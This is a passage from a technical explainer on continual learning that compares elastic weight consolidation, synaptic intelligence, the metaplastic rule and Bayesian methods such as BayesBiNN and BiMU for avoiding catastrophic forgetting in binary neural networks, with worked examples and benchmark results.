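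In a test with three permuted MNIST tasks, a network with plain training forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to all the weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network retained the old tasks and still learned the new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also measured how much the important weights of two tasks overlapped. When the pixel shuffles were very different, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but shared weights in the layers near the output.

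They then trained a game-playing network on sets of ten Atari games, capping each game's score at 1, the score for human-level play. With plain training, the total across all ten games stayed below 1, while elastic weight consolidation let the network learn several games. Besides the penalty, that system stored recent experience for replay and had some parameters specific to each game.

A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method reduces forgetting but slightly worsens performance on new tasks. It did not fully match the original accuracy. On ten permuted MNIST tasks with ten epochs each, only the first task benefited clearly, partly because plain training caused little forgetting in their setup. They also tried stopping early when the error on all tasks so far began to rise. Forgetting of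 old tasks triggered the stop after only about two epochs on most tasks, so this kind of early stopping can itself hide forgetting.

### Importance summed along the training path

Elastic weight consolidation estimates importance only at the end of each task, in a separate phase. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead gave each weight a running total of its contribution to lowering the loss. For a small step, weight k changes the loss by about gₖΔwₖ, its gradient times its movement. Summing over the whole of training gives

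ωₖ = −Σ gₖΔwₖ

If the steps are small enough, these totals add up to the entire fall in the loss. At the end of the task, the method divides each one by the square of the weight's net movement Dₖ:

Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Dₖ² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Training on the next task then adds the penalty c Σ Ωₖ(wₖ − aₖ)², where c sets its strength.

Suppose a single full-precision weight starts at 0 and the loss is ½(w − 3)². Training moves the weight to 3 and lowers the loss by 4.5. The importance is 4.5/3² = 0.5, so with c = 1 the penalty is 0.5(w − 3)², which is exactly the old loss. The match is only approximate when many weights interact. Gradients from small batches also add noise, which tends to inflate the totals, so c usually has to be below 1.

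Zenke and colleagues updated the totals during training but fixed the penalty at the end of each task, so the method requires task boundaries. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares its own method with a version that doesn't need them. That version recalculates importance after every update and always pulls the weights towards their values at the start of training, but those values are not a solution to any earlier task.

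### Why only one of them suits binary weights

Laborieux and colleagues applied elastic weight consolidation to binary networks by computing the Fisher information and the penalty at the binary weights. This works because the method needs only gradients and a distance from the old solution. A binary weight adds nothing to the penalty if it keeps its old value and 2λFᵢ if it flips, since flipping moves it by 2.

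With binary weights, however, the penalty reverses harmful flips instead of preventing them. While the binary weight still has its old value, the penalty's gradient is zero, so nothing resists the hidden weight's drift towards zero. After the flip, the penalty pushes the hidden weight back with a gradient of size 2λFᵢ. Penalizing movement of the hidden weight would be a poor substitute, because a hidden weight can move a long way without affecting the output.

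Synaptic intelligence adapts badly. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes its importance as a first-order estimate of the change in loss after each step, and such an estimate is unreliable for jumps of 2. Take the binary weight from the earlier example whose ideal value is 0.9, with the loss ½(w − 0.9)². It repeatedly flips from +1 to −1 and back:

| Flip | Estimated fall in loss | Actual fall in loss |
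|---|---|---|
| From +1 to −1 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| From −1 to +1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Whole cycle | 4.0 | 0 |

Every cycle adds 4 to the weight's importance, even though the loss returns to its starting value. If the weight ends at its starting value, its net movement is zero and only ξ keeps the importance finite. A weight that starts at the right value and never flips gets an importance of zero, no matter how much the task depends on it.

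Using the hidden weight's movement to calculate importance does not solve the problem. If the ideal value is 3, the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the binary weight stays at +1 with a gradient of −2, and the hidden weight rises by 0.2 at every step. After t steps, the products of gradient size and movement add up to 0.4t. Dividing this by the squared total movement, 0.04t², gives an importance of 10/t. The importance falls from 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.01 after 1,000, only because training lasted longer. Laborieux and colleagues found that synaptic intelligence performed poorly in binary networks, but that in full-precision networks it needed fewer weights than their binary method to reach the same accuracy.

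### The metaplastic rule

The rule that Laborieux and colleagues published in its final form in May 2021 changes only how easily a large hidden weight moves back towards zero. It leaves an update alone if the update pushes the hidden weight h away from zero. If the update pushes h towards zero, the rule multiplies it by

f(h) = 1 − tanh²(m·h)

The number m sets how quickly protection grows with the size of h, and m = 0 gives conventional training. When h is near zero, the factor is almost 1, so the weight is updated as usual. The team used m = 1.35 in its main tests. At that setting, once the size of h exceeds about 1, each further increase of 0.26 roughly halves the factor. This imitates the cascade model, in which flip probabilities also halve.

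The table shows the effect at m = 1.35 for updates that would otherwise lower the hidden weight by 0.01 per step.

| Hidden weight | Share of the update that remains | Steps to zero, conventional | Steps to zero, metaplastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 50 | 58 |
| 1 | 24% | 100 | 187 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 200 | about 2,150 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 300 | about 30,700 |
| 5 | 0.0005% | 500 | about 6.7 million |

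With this rule, a hidden weight of 3 withstands about 51 epochs of opposing updates instead of half an epoch. The rule adds no penalty to the loss and stores no copy of the old weights.

### What the size of a hidden weight measures

The rule protects the right weights only if large hidden weights belong to important binary weights. Laborieux and colleagues proved a link for quadratic losses under straight-through training with plain gradient descent. Suppose a binary weight has settled while its hidden weight keeps moving away from zero by an average of r per step. Flipping the binary weight then raises the loss, on average, by

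2r/η + 2c

where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature along that weight. This follows from the earlier formula for the cost of a flip, −2wg + 2c, because the drift r equals −ηwg.

The theorem holds in the example with an ideal value of 3, where the loss is ½(w − 3)² and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient at +1 is −2, so the drift is 0.2 per step. The theorem then gives an increase in loss of 2 · 0.2/0.1 + 2 · 1 = 6 from flipping the weight to −1. Direct calculation gives the same increase, from 2 at +1 to 8 at −1.

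The hidden weight reflects only the slope's part of the increase in loss from flipping. A weight with curvature 4 and an ideal value of 1.25 has a gradient of −1 at +1, so its hidden weight grows by 0.1 per step, half as fast as in the previous example. But flipping it raises the loss by 10, with 2 from the slope and 8 from the curvature. Ranking the two weights by the size of their hidden weights would therefore put them in the wrong order. The Fisher penalty has roughly the opposite problem, since it estimates the curvature's part and leaves out the slope's.

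The theorem does not cover weights that never settle. The weight with an ideal value of 0.9 has a hidden weight that stays close to zero, although flipping it from +1 to −1 raises the loss by 1.8. This would do little harm if all weights had the same curvature c and did not interact, because flipping a settled weight would always raise the loss by more than 2c and flipping an oscillating one would raise it by less. That ordering is not guaranteed in real networks, where curvatures differ and weights interact.

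All of the team's experiments used Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's averaged gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a steady gradient of 2 and a steady gradient of 0.2 move their hidden weights equally fast. A hidden weight's size therefore reflects the consistency of its gradient's direction more than the gradient's size. A consistent direction may be a good sign that a weight is important, but the theorem does not establish that.

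### Six tasks with and without protection

Laborieux and colleagues tested the rule on six permuted MNIST tasks, training a binary network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units for 40 epochs per task. They compared the rule with elastic weight consolidation and two controls. One control gave the weights random importance values. The other divided the learning rate by ten at each new task, the best schedule they tried. The table gives final test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

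| Task | No protection | Random importance | Falling learning rate | Elastic weight consolidation | Metaplastic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 29.0 | 71.1 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 29.0 | 87.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 32.7 | 86.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 35.1 | 63.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 47.7 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| 6 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 96.8 | 97.3 |

Without protection, the network's accuracy fell to about chance on every task except the last. With the metaplastic rule or the Fisher penalty, it ended close to 97% on all six tasks, nearly matching the 97.4% of a network trained on one task. Networks with binary weights can therefore avoid forgetting on this scale.

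In the control experiments, protecting weights at random retained little, so choosing the right weights matters. The falling learning rate slowed all weights equally and still reached an average of 79.5%, compared with 24.3% for no protection and 96.9% for the metaplastic rule. Uniform slowing therefore prevented much of the forgetting without any measure of importance, but it also gave the worst result on the newest task.

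After the first task, about 10 million of the second layer's 16.8 million hidden weights were still near zero, which left them available for the next task. After the second task, the distribution of hidden weights showed separate groups consolidated for each task.

The six-task comparison makes the metaplastic rule look slightly better than it is. Over ten tasks, elastic weight consolidation did better across the network sizes tested, and Laborieux and colleagues state only that their method approaches the accuracy of methods that use task boundaries. They present its ability to work without boundaries as its main advantage. Cottart and colleagues nevertheless list the method among those that need boundaries. Their version needs the task's identity to select the right set of normalization parameters.

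### Network size and data that arrive in parts

Larger networks could hold more tasks when trained sequentially under the metaplastic rule. Of the network sizes that Laborieux and colleagues tried, only the largest stayed above 95% accuracy as far as the eighth permuted MNIST task. With joint training, every size learned ten tasks with more than 95% accuracy, so the smaller networks had enough capacity, and their failure came from learning the tasks in sequence with this rule.

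Another test compared a metaplastic convolutional network trained on two digit datasets, MNIST and the smaller USPS, with a pair of separate networks, each trained on one dataset and with half as many hidden units. The metaplastic network was more accurate at first, but halving the units of a convolutional network removes more than half of its weights. When the metaplastic network had exactly twice as many weights as each separate network, it only matched their accuracy. Its remaining advantage was that it did not have to be told which of the two networks to use.

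The rule can also help within a single task. Laborieux and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST into subsets of 1,000 images and trained on one subset after another, without returning to earlier ones. They did the same with larger subsets of CIFAR-10. According to Zenke and Laborieux, the metaplastic networks outperformed conventional binary networks by a large margin and performed almost as well as networks trained jointly with the same number of updates.

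Every subset contained all of the classes, which makes the test easier than many real data streams. The team therefore also divided the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into two groups and trained a metaplastic classifier on one group after the other, using features from a pretrained network. A conventional classifier quickly forgot the first group, while the metaplastic one kept good accuracy on it but did not match joint training. Giving the units separate thresholds for the two groups improved the results, but required knowing which group each image belonged to.

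### The same rule on full-precision weights

As a further control, Laborieux and colleagues applied the rule to a full-precision network with the same architecture. That network kept at most three of the six tasks above 90%, while the binary network kept all six near 97%.

In a full-precision network, training has to find the right size for each weight, and that size can be small even for an important weight. A weight with an ideal value of 0.1 and a curvature of 100 matters far more than one with an ideal value of 3 and a curvature of 0.01, but the rule would protect the second and leave the first almost free to change. The rule would also interfere with ordinary learning. If a weight with an ideal value of 3 overshoots to 3.2, the rule removes more than 99.9% of each update that would bring it back.

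A hidden weight can keep growing in magnitude as a record of past updates, and training can slow its return toward zero without changing the network's output. The control shows that this rule needs such a record, but not that binary networks forget less than full-precision ones, because a full-precision weight can also have a separate record. Synaptic intelligence provides one, and elastic weight consolidation stores an importance value and an old value for every weight.

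In 2024, Zenke and Laborieux considered it an open question whether similar principles could extend to synapses that are not binary. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) gave one answer by introducing MESU, which learns a spread for each full-precision weight that controls how easily the weight changes. MESU is meant to avoid both forgetting and the opposite failure, in which old knowledge blocks new learning.

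### Consolidated weights rarely become free again

The protection is close to permanent. At m = 1.35, a hidden weight of 5 would need about 6.7 million opposing updates of 0.01, or more than 11,000 epochs, to return to zero. Laborieux and colleagues also tried a version that left updates unchanged until a hidden weight reached a threshold magnitude, then blocked all opposing updates. Accuracy on ten tasks fell only modestly, so the original rule must already have frozen most of the weights it protected.

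Even uninformative gradients can contribute to the freezing. Suppose random updates push a hidden weight of 0.5 up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. The rule leaves the upward steps unchanged but shrinks the downward ones to about 0.0065, so the hidden weight rises by 0.0017 per step on average. This drift speeds up as protection grows. In conventional training, the same updates would cancel out on average.

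As more weights freeze, fewer remain for new tasks. In the ten-task test, the first tasks kept their original accuracy, but the last ones reached lower accuracy. When Cottart and colleagues trained a much smaller network on a sequence of 1,000 tasks, its accuracy on new tasks fell to chance.

Full-precision networks have the same problem in a milder form. On the last five tasks of that 1,000-task test, plain training averaged 66.6%, synaptic intelligence 74.4%, and a version of elastic weight consolidation that gradually discounts old importance 81.8%. But the MMRR scores imply that accuracy on new tasks had fallen below its best by 2.3 points with plain training, about 20 points with synaptic intelligence, and about 15 points with elastic weight consolidation. The latter two methods scored higher because they forgot recent tasks less, even though they had become worse at learning new ones.

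Laborieux and colleagues also looked for a rule for binary weights that would let old tasks fade. They first gave each weight several hidden variables that change at different speeds, following Benna and Fusi's coupled-variable synapse. In all 21 settings they tried, the network retained something of the two tasks before the latest one but almost nothing older. Gradients from the same task repeatedly push in similar directions, unlike the unrelated memories in Benna and Fusi's theory, and overwhelm the weak influence of the slow variables.

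The approach worked once the team reduced the flow between variables according to their size, much as in the simpler rule, and added a direct link from the slowest variable to the fastest. With four hidden variables per weight, the network could keep learning while it gradually forgot its oldest tasks. In a run of 20 tasks, the distribution of the hidden variables stopped changing, so the weights did not become steadily more rigid. The network remembered fewer tasks in this steady state than near the start of training.

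Several hidden variables per weight also take up memory and are hard to build into hardware. Laborieux and colleagues favoured the simpler rule for memristive devices, tiny electronic components whose resistance depends on their past. In many of these devices, repeated programming changes the shape of a conductive filament and makes the device harder to reprogram, which resembles the effect of the factor f(h). Later simulations used random rounding to preserve small updates and reduced the metaplastic hidden weight to 16 levels without losing accuracy on the Fashion-MNIST stream. Each hidden weight would then need only four bits, but this would not by itself make the frozen weights easier to change.

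## Learning a probability for each binary weight

The metaplastic rule assumes that a binary weight is important if its hidden weight is large, which is only roughly true. A Bayesian approach gives the hidden weight an exact meaning. The network learns a probability p that each binary weight is +1, and the hidden weight measures how far p is from 50%.

### From a weight to a distribution

The probability p that a binary weight is +1 can change in small steps, such as from 0.50 to 0.51, whereas the weight itself can only switch between +1 and -1. Training then lowers the expected loss, the average loss of networks whose weights are drawn at random with these probabilities. The earlier weight with an ideal value of 0.9 has a loss of 0.005 at +1 and 1.805 at -1. Its expected loss is 1.805 − 1.8p, so raising p by 0.01 lowers the expected loss by 0.018. The slope is the same for every p, so training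 always pushes p upward and does not cause the cycling between +1 and -1 that occurred under straight-through training.

Most methods store the probability as a parameter λ, which can be any real number (and is unrelated to the penalty strength λ in elastic weight consolidation):

λ = ½ log[p / (1 − p)]

The weight's mean is then tanh(λ) and its variance is 1 − tanh²(λ).

| λ | Probability of +1 | Mean | Variance |
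|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.995 | 0.0099 |

Negative values of λ favour -1 in the same way. The sign of λ gives the preferred binary value and its size gives the strength of the preference, as with a hidden weight.

The methods in this section treat the weights as independent, which loses some information. In the earlier three-weight example, the only settings that solved both tasks were (+, +, -) and (+, -, +). Independent probabilities cannot express the rule that the second and third weights must differ. If the first weight is fixed at +1 and the other two each have a 50% chance of being +1, only half of the sampled networks solve both tasks.

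### The old distribution as the new prior

In Bayes' rule, a prior distribution describes what is known before new data arrive, and a posterior describes what is known afterwards. For a task sequence, the posterior from the old tasks can serve as the prior for the next one. Training on task B then minimizes

expected loss on B + KL(new distribution ‖ old distribution)

For one weight that moves from λ₀ to λ, the KL term is

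(λ − λ₀) tanh λ − log(cosh λ / cosh λ₀)

Suppose task B works better with a weight of −1, and training on it moves λ to −1. If the weight was equally likely to be +1 or −1 after task A (λ₀ = 0), the KL term is 0.33. If λ₀ was 3, the KL term is 4.92, or 15 times as much. Moving λ from 3 to 5 is half as large a change as moving it from 3 to −1, but the KL term is only 0.002 because the weight is almost always +1 at either value. The KL term therefore penalizes changes in the weight's likely value, but barely penalizes changes in λ that have no effect on the network.

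With a single weight, this procedure does as well learning the tasks in sequence as learning them jointly. Suppose both tasks' losses have a curvature of 1, and the ideal value is 1.5 for task A and -1 for task B. Starting from λ = 0, training on A gives λ = 1.5. Training on B then adds -1, which gives λ = 0.5 and a 73% probability of +1. Joint training also favours +1, because the combined loss is 2.125 at +1 and 3.125 at -1. Straight-through training on B alone would eventually flip the weight to -1 and leave it there.

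### BayesBiNN

Meng, Bachmann and Khan (2020), in *Training Binary Neural Networks using the Bayesian Learning Rule*, turned this idea into a training method called BayesBiNN. They knew of no earlier work on task sequences with binary networks. Backpropagation cannot follow a sampled weight that jumps between two values, so the method uses a softened sample:

w = tanh[(λ + δ) / τ]

Here δ is random noise and τ, the temperature, is a small positive number. The lower the temperature, the closer most samples are to +1 or -1. Each update moves λ a small fraction of the way towards λ_old − s·g, where λ_old is the value from the earlier tasks, g is the gradient and s is a scaling factor. If a weight doesn't matter for the new task, its λ drifts back to its old value.

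Without the noise and at a low temperature, the softened sample is nearly the sign of λ, and the method closely resembles straight-through training. Meng and colleagues see this as a justification for straight-through training, whose hidden weights play the role of λ. The two methods perform similarly on single datasets. BayesBiNN reached 93.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.55% for straight-through training and 93.90% for a full-precision network.

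The team tested continual learning on permuted MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, binary weights and ordinary activations. The network trained for 100 epochs per task. In a control, the prior stayed at 50% for every weight instead of carrying over from the previous task. The control did badly on past tasks, which the network with the learned prior retained much better. The rest of the method was the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prior.

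The quadratic penalty in elastic weight consolidation can work in binary networks, though its justification is weaker there. Laborieux and colleagues used it to keep six tasks near 97%. Meng and colleagues had earlier doubted that such a penalty would be useful, since being close to the old value means little for a weight with only two possible values.

### A perceptron with two teachers

The 2023 study by Li and colleagues applies the same principle to a case simple enough that we can calculate the forgetting. Two "teacher" perceptrons with random binary weights each label a set of random inputs. A "student" perceptron with the same number of binary weights learns from the first teacher's examples, then from the second's. The teachers agree on a fraction (1 + r)/2 of their weights, where r is their similarity and ranges from −1 to 1.

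The student's test error on a task is arccos(q)/π, where q is the average product of its weights and the weights of that task's teacher. Some forgetting is unavoidable unless the teachers are identical. If r = 0 and the student copies the second teacher exactly, its error on the first task is 50%, the same as guessing. If it instead matches each teacher on half of the weights where they differ, its error is 33% on both tasks. At r = 0.5, the same compromise gives 23% on both.

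Li and colleagues used the replica method to predict how much a student trained with the KL term would learn and forget. Their calculation treats the first task's solution as a fixed reference that pulls the second task's solution toward it. It predicts that the student needs fewer examples of the second task when the teachers are similar, and many more when r is negative. Multiplying the KL term by 0.1 makes the second task easier to learn but makes the student forget much more of the first. Simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 weights matched the predictions well, except near the number of examples at which the second task suddenly becomes learnable.

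Learning probabilities also changed how the student learned a single task. In a direct search over binary weights, theory predicts a sudden jump from poor to perfect performance at about 1.245 examples per weight, but practical searches can stay stuck at poor solutions well beyond that point. With probabilities, the student avoided getting stuck. Its error fell continuously and reached zero at about 1.7 examples per weight, which is still above the theoretical minimum. Li and colleagues limit this result to single-layer networks.

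### The link to the Fisher penalty

When λ changes by a small amount Δλ, the KL term is approximately

½ (1 − tanh²λ)(Δλ)²

Li and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the Fisher penalty in elastic weight consolidation, and they describe that method as a special case of theirs. The penalties are less alike than this suggests, because elastic weight consolidation uses the Fisher information of the network's predictions on the old task, whereas the factor here is the Fisher information of the weight's own distribution. This factor is smallest for the most certain weights.

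A small change Δm in the mean weight incurs a penalty of about ½(Δm)² divided by the variance. The same change is therefore penalized about 100 times as much at λ = 3 as at λ = 0. This protects the old task indirectly, because the variance is small only if the old data consistently favoured one value.

For deep networks, the team used a version that needs no task boundaries. Its KL term penalizes divergence from the previous training step instead of the previous task, which by itself only discourages large steps. Most of the long-term protection probably comes from the factor 1 − tanh²λ (for a scale of 1), which multiplies every update. The metaplastic rule with m = 1 uses the same factor but applies it only to updates towards zero.

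Li and colleagues compared their method with the metaplastic rule on MNIST followed by Fashion-MNIST, on the reverse order, and on five permuted MNIST tasks. Averaged over five runs, their method learned better and forgot less in all three tests. But the permuted MNIST networks had 512 units per hidden layer, compared with 4,096 in the main experiments by Laborieux and colleagues. Li and colleagues warn that the metaplastic rule can fail in networks that are too small. The results favour learned probabilities in modest-sized networks but don't show which method is better in large ones.

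### Saturation

As Li and colleagues' network learned the five tasks, the average variance of its weights fell, apart from a slight rise after each task switch. Most weights in the earlier layers became hard to change. Meng and colleagues had also found that their network's weights became more deterministic with every task.

Both observations follow from evidence adding up in λ. Suppose each batch adds 0.1 to a weight's λ. After 30 batches λ is 3, and after one epoch of 600 batches it is 60, which makes the probability of -1 about one in 10⁵². The sampled weight is then in practice always the same, which Cottart and colleagues call saturation. Undoing this would take another 600 batches of equally strong opposing evidence.

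Gradient training can make the reversal even slower. The slope of the expected loss with respect to λ contains the factor 1 − tanh²λ, so other things being equal, the slope at λ = 3 is 1% of its value at λ = 0. BayesBiNN's scaling factor compensates for this in principle, but the slope of its softened samples also shrinks toward zero as they approach +1 or −1.

Repeated training on the same data worsens the problem. Bayes' rule assumes that each batch brings new information, so a network that updates on the same images repeatedly becomes more certain than the data justify.

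### Removing old evidence

Full-precision weights have a similar problem, since the spread of a learned distribution can shrink towards zero. *Bayesian Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty* (Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of MESU, which gives each weight a mean and a spread. This version maintained its performance over 100 permuted MNIST tasks without task boundaries.

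*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) derived MESU from a rule that keeps only the last N batches of evidence. When a new batch arrives, the exact rule would add its evidence and subtract that of the oldest batch. The oldest batch is no longer available, so the method assumes that all the batches in memory contributed equally and subtracts 1/N of the total. For a single binary weight, this gives

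λ ← λ + new evidence − (λ − λ_prior)/N

where λ_prior is the value before any training, usually 0. The memory has no sharp edge, since old evidence fades exponentially and about 37% of it remains after N batches.

With N = 30 and evidence of 0.1 per batch, λ levels off at 3 however long the task lasts. If a new task then gives evidence of −0.1 per batch, λ changes sign after about 21 batches. Helwegen and colleagues' optimizer Bop has the same property.

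In full-precision networks with 50 hidden units, MESU averaged 91.3% accuracy on the last five of 200 permuted MNIST tasks. A closely related Bayesian method without a forgetting mechanism fell below 70% on those five, but had a higher average over all 200 tasks. Removing old evidence kept the network able to learn new tasks but reduced its accuracy on the oldest ones.

### The BiMU rule

Cottart and colleagues adapted this principle to binary weights in BiMU. For each weight, the rule looks for the λ that minimizes

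expected loss + (1 − 1/N) · KL(new ‖ previous) + (1/N) · KL(new ‖ prior)

The approximate solution is the update

λ ← λ − η [g + (λ − λ_prior)(1 − tanh²λ)/N]

where g is the slope of the expected loss with respect to λ, and η is a step size that differs from weight to weight. Four parts work together:

- **Data.** The slope g moves λ in the direction that lowers the loss on the current example.
- **Relaxation.** The second term in the brackets pulls λ back towards the prior. With a prior of 0, the pull is 0.42/N at λ = 1, 0.03/N at λ = 3 and less than 0.001/N at λ = 5.
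- **Stability.** The KL term for the previous distribution has no slope at the starting point, so it adds nothing inside the brackets. It acts through η, by limiting how far λ can move in one step.
- **Step size.** The formula is 1/η = (1 − tanh²λ) + 2g·tanh λ + 2|g| + 1/α, where α is the largest step size allowed.

The relaxation is too weak to free a saturated weight quickly, so it has to limit λ while λ is still growing. It can because g also contains the factor 1 − tanh²λ, which cancels when the two terms balance. Under steady evidence, λ therefore stops at N times the evidence per step, as in the simpler rule above.

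The step size depends on the direction of the push. With λ = 3, α = 1 and a slope of magnitude 1, the step size is 0.98 if the push agrees with the weight's current sign and 0.20 if it opposes it. This asymmetry resembles the metaplastic rule, but here it follows from the Bayesian derivation. One part of the exact formula needs the curvature of the loss, which is hard to estimate from single examples, so Cottart and colleagues replaced that part with 2|g| + 1/α. This keeps the step size positive and below α. In the experiments, they also scaled the loss and KL terms by tuned constants.

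### A thousand tasks

The table gives results for the 1,000-task permuted MNIST test. Accuracies are in percent, and backward transfer is in percentage points for the networks with 100 hidden units.

| Method | One task, 100 units | Last five tasks, 100 units | Last five tasks, 2,000 units | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | 94.67 | 90.30 | 95.20 | −81.9 |
| BayesBiNN | 93.22 | 41.12 | 86.61 | −39.0 |
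| Synaptic Metaplasticity | 71.40 | 10.27 | 10.34 | −0.1 |
| MESU (full precision) | 96.10 | 91.69 | 92.99 | not reported |

BiMU nearly matched MESU in the small network and did better in the large one. BayesBiNN learned a single task almost as well as BiMU but had lost much of its plasticity by the end. Its MMRR of 2.04 means its accuracy on the newest task was 49 points below its best, or about 44% if its best was close to its single-task score. Its five-task average was only slightly lower than its accuracy on the newest task, so forgetting within those five tasks explains little of its poor result.

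BayesBiNN had also largely lost its ability to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Cottart and colleagues tested whether the networks' predictions were less certain for clothing images than for permuted digits, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BiMU scored 0.99 and BayesBiNN scored 0.57.

BiMU's 90.30% covers only tasks 996 to 1,000, and its backward transfer reflects that it forgets older tasks by design. If its accuracy right after learning each task averaged about 94%, its final accuracy on earlier tasks averaged about 12%, barely above guessing. Some loss of this kind was probably unavoidable, because the small network has 79,400 binary weights, or about 79 bits for each of 1,000 unrelated tasks.

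The shorter OpenLORIS-Object test is better evidence about retention because its score averages all 12 tasks. With 25,088 raw features, BiMU averaged 90.6%, BayesBiNN 89.4%, MESU 87.8% and Synaptic Metaplasticity 86.7%. Backward transfer was −5.3 points for BiMU and −4.0 for BayesBiNN, so BiMU forgot slightly more but had learned the tasks better. With 8,192 standardized features, MESU scored higher than BiMU, 92.6% to 91.0%.

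Deliberate forgetting accounts for only part of BiMU's advantage over BayesBiNN. In a test with 100 permuted MNIST tasks, BiMU with N = 700 reached 90.3% accuracy on the last five, compared with 67.9% for BayesBiNN. BiMU still reached 83.7% with N = 100,000, which nearly turns off the forgetting. Most of the gap over 100 tasks therefore came from other differences between the methods, and Cottart and colleagues attribute it to the step size.

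The activation function also contributed to BiMU's lead over BayesBiNN. Both methods used a new function that outputs 1 when a unit's weighted sum is far from zero in either direction, and 0 otherwise. When both used the usual sign function instead, the lead shrank from 23 points to 15. Synaptic Metaplasticity kept the sign function in the main test because the new function reduced its single-task accuracy to 13.2%.

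### Small networks and full-precision probabilities

All of these task sequences used small binary networks. The permuted MNIST networks had one or two hidden layers and classified simple images, and the OpenLORIS-Object test trained only one layer. Meng and colleagues also trained a deep convolutional network with binary weights, but only on one dataset at a time.

The probabilities also use up the memory that binary weights save. BiMU stores a 32-bit λ for each weight, so its 100-unit network takes 0.32 megabytes during training, the same as a full-precision network with plain gradient descent. That is a third of what straight-through training with Adam needs, but 32 times the size of the binary weights alone. A device that has to estimate uncertainty must also keep λ after training, because it uses the probabilities to sample several networks and compare their outputs.

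BiMU updates are also slow. Cottart and colleagues timed a layer with 512 inputs and 16 outputs on a microcontroller. One BiMU update took 14.0 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as a straight-through update, while one forward pass took 0.72 milliseconds. They therefore tried updating only when ten sampled networks disagreed enough about an image. On a version of OpenLORIS-Object in which some classes were rare, BiMU reached 88.7% accuracy when it updated on 3.1% of the images and 87.8% when it updated on all of them.
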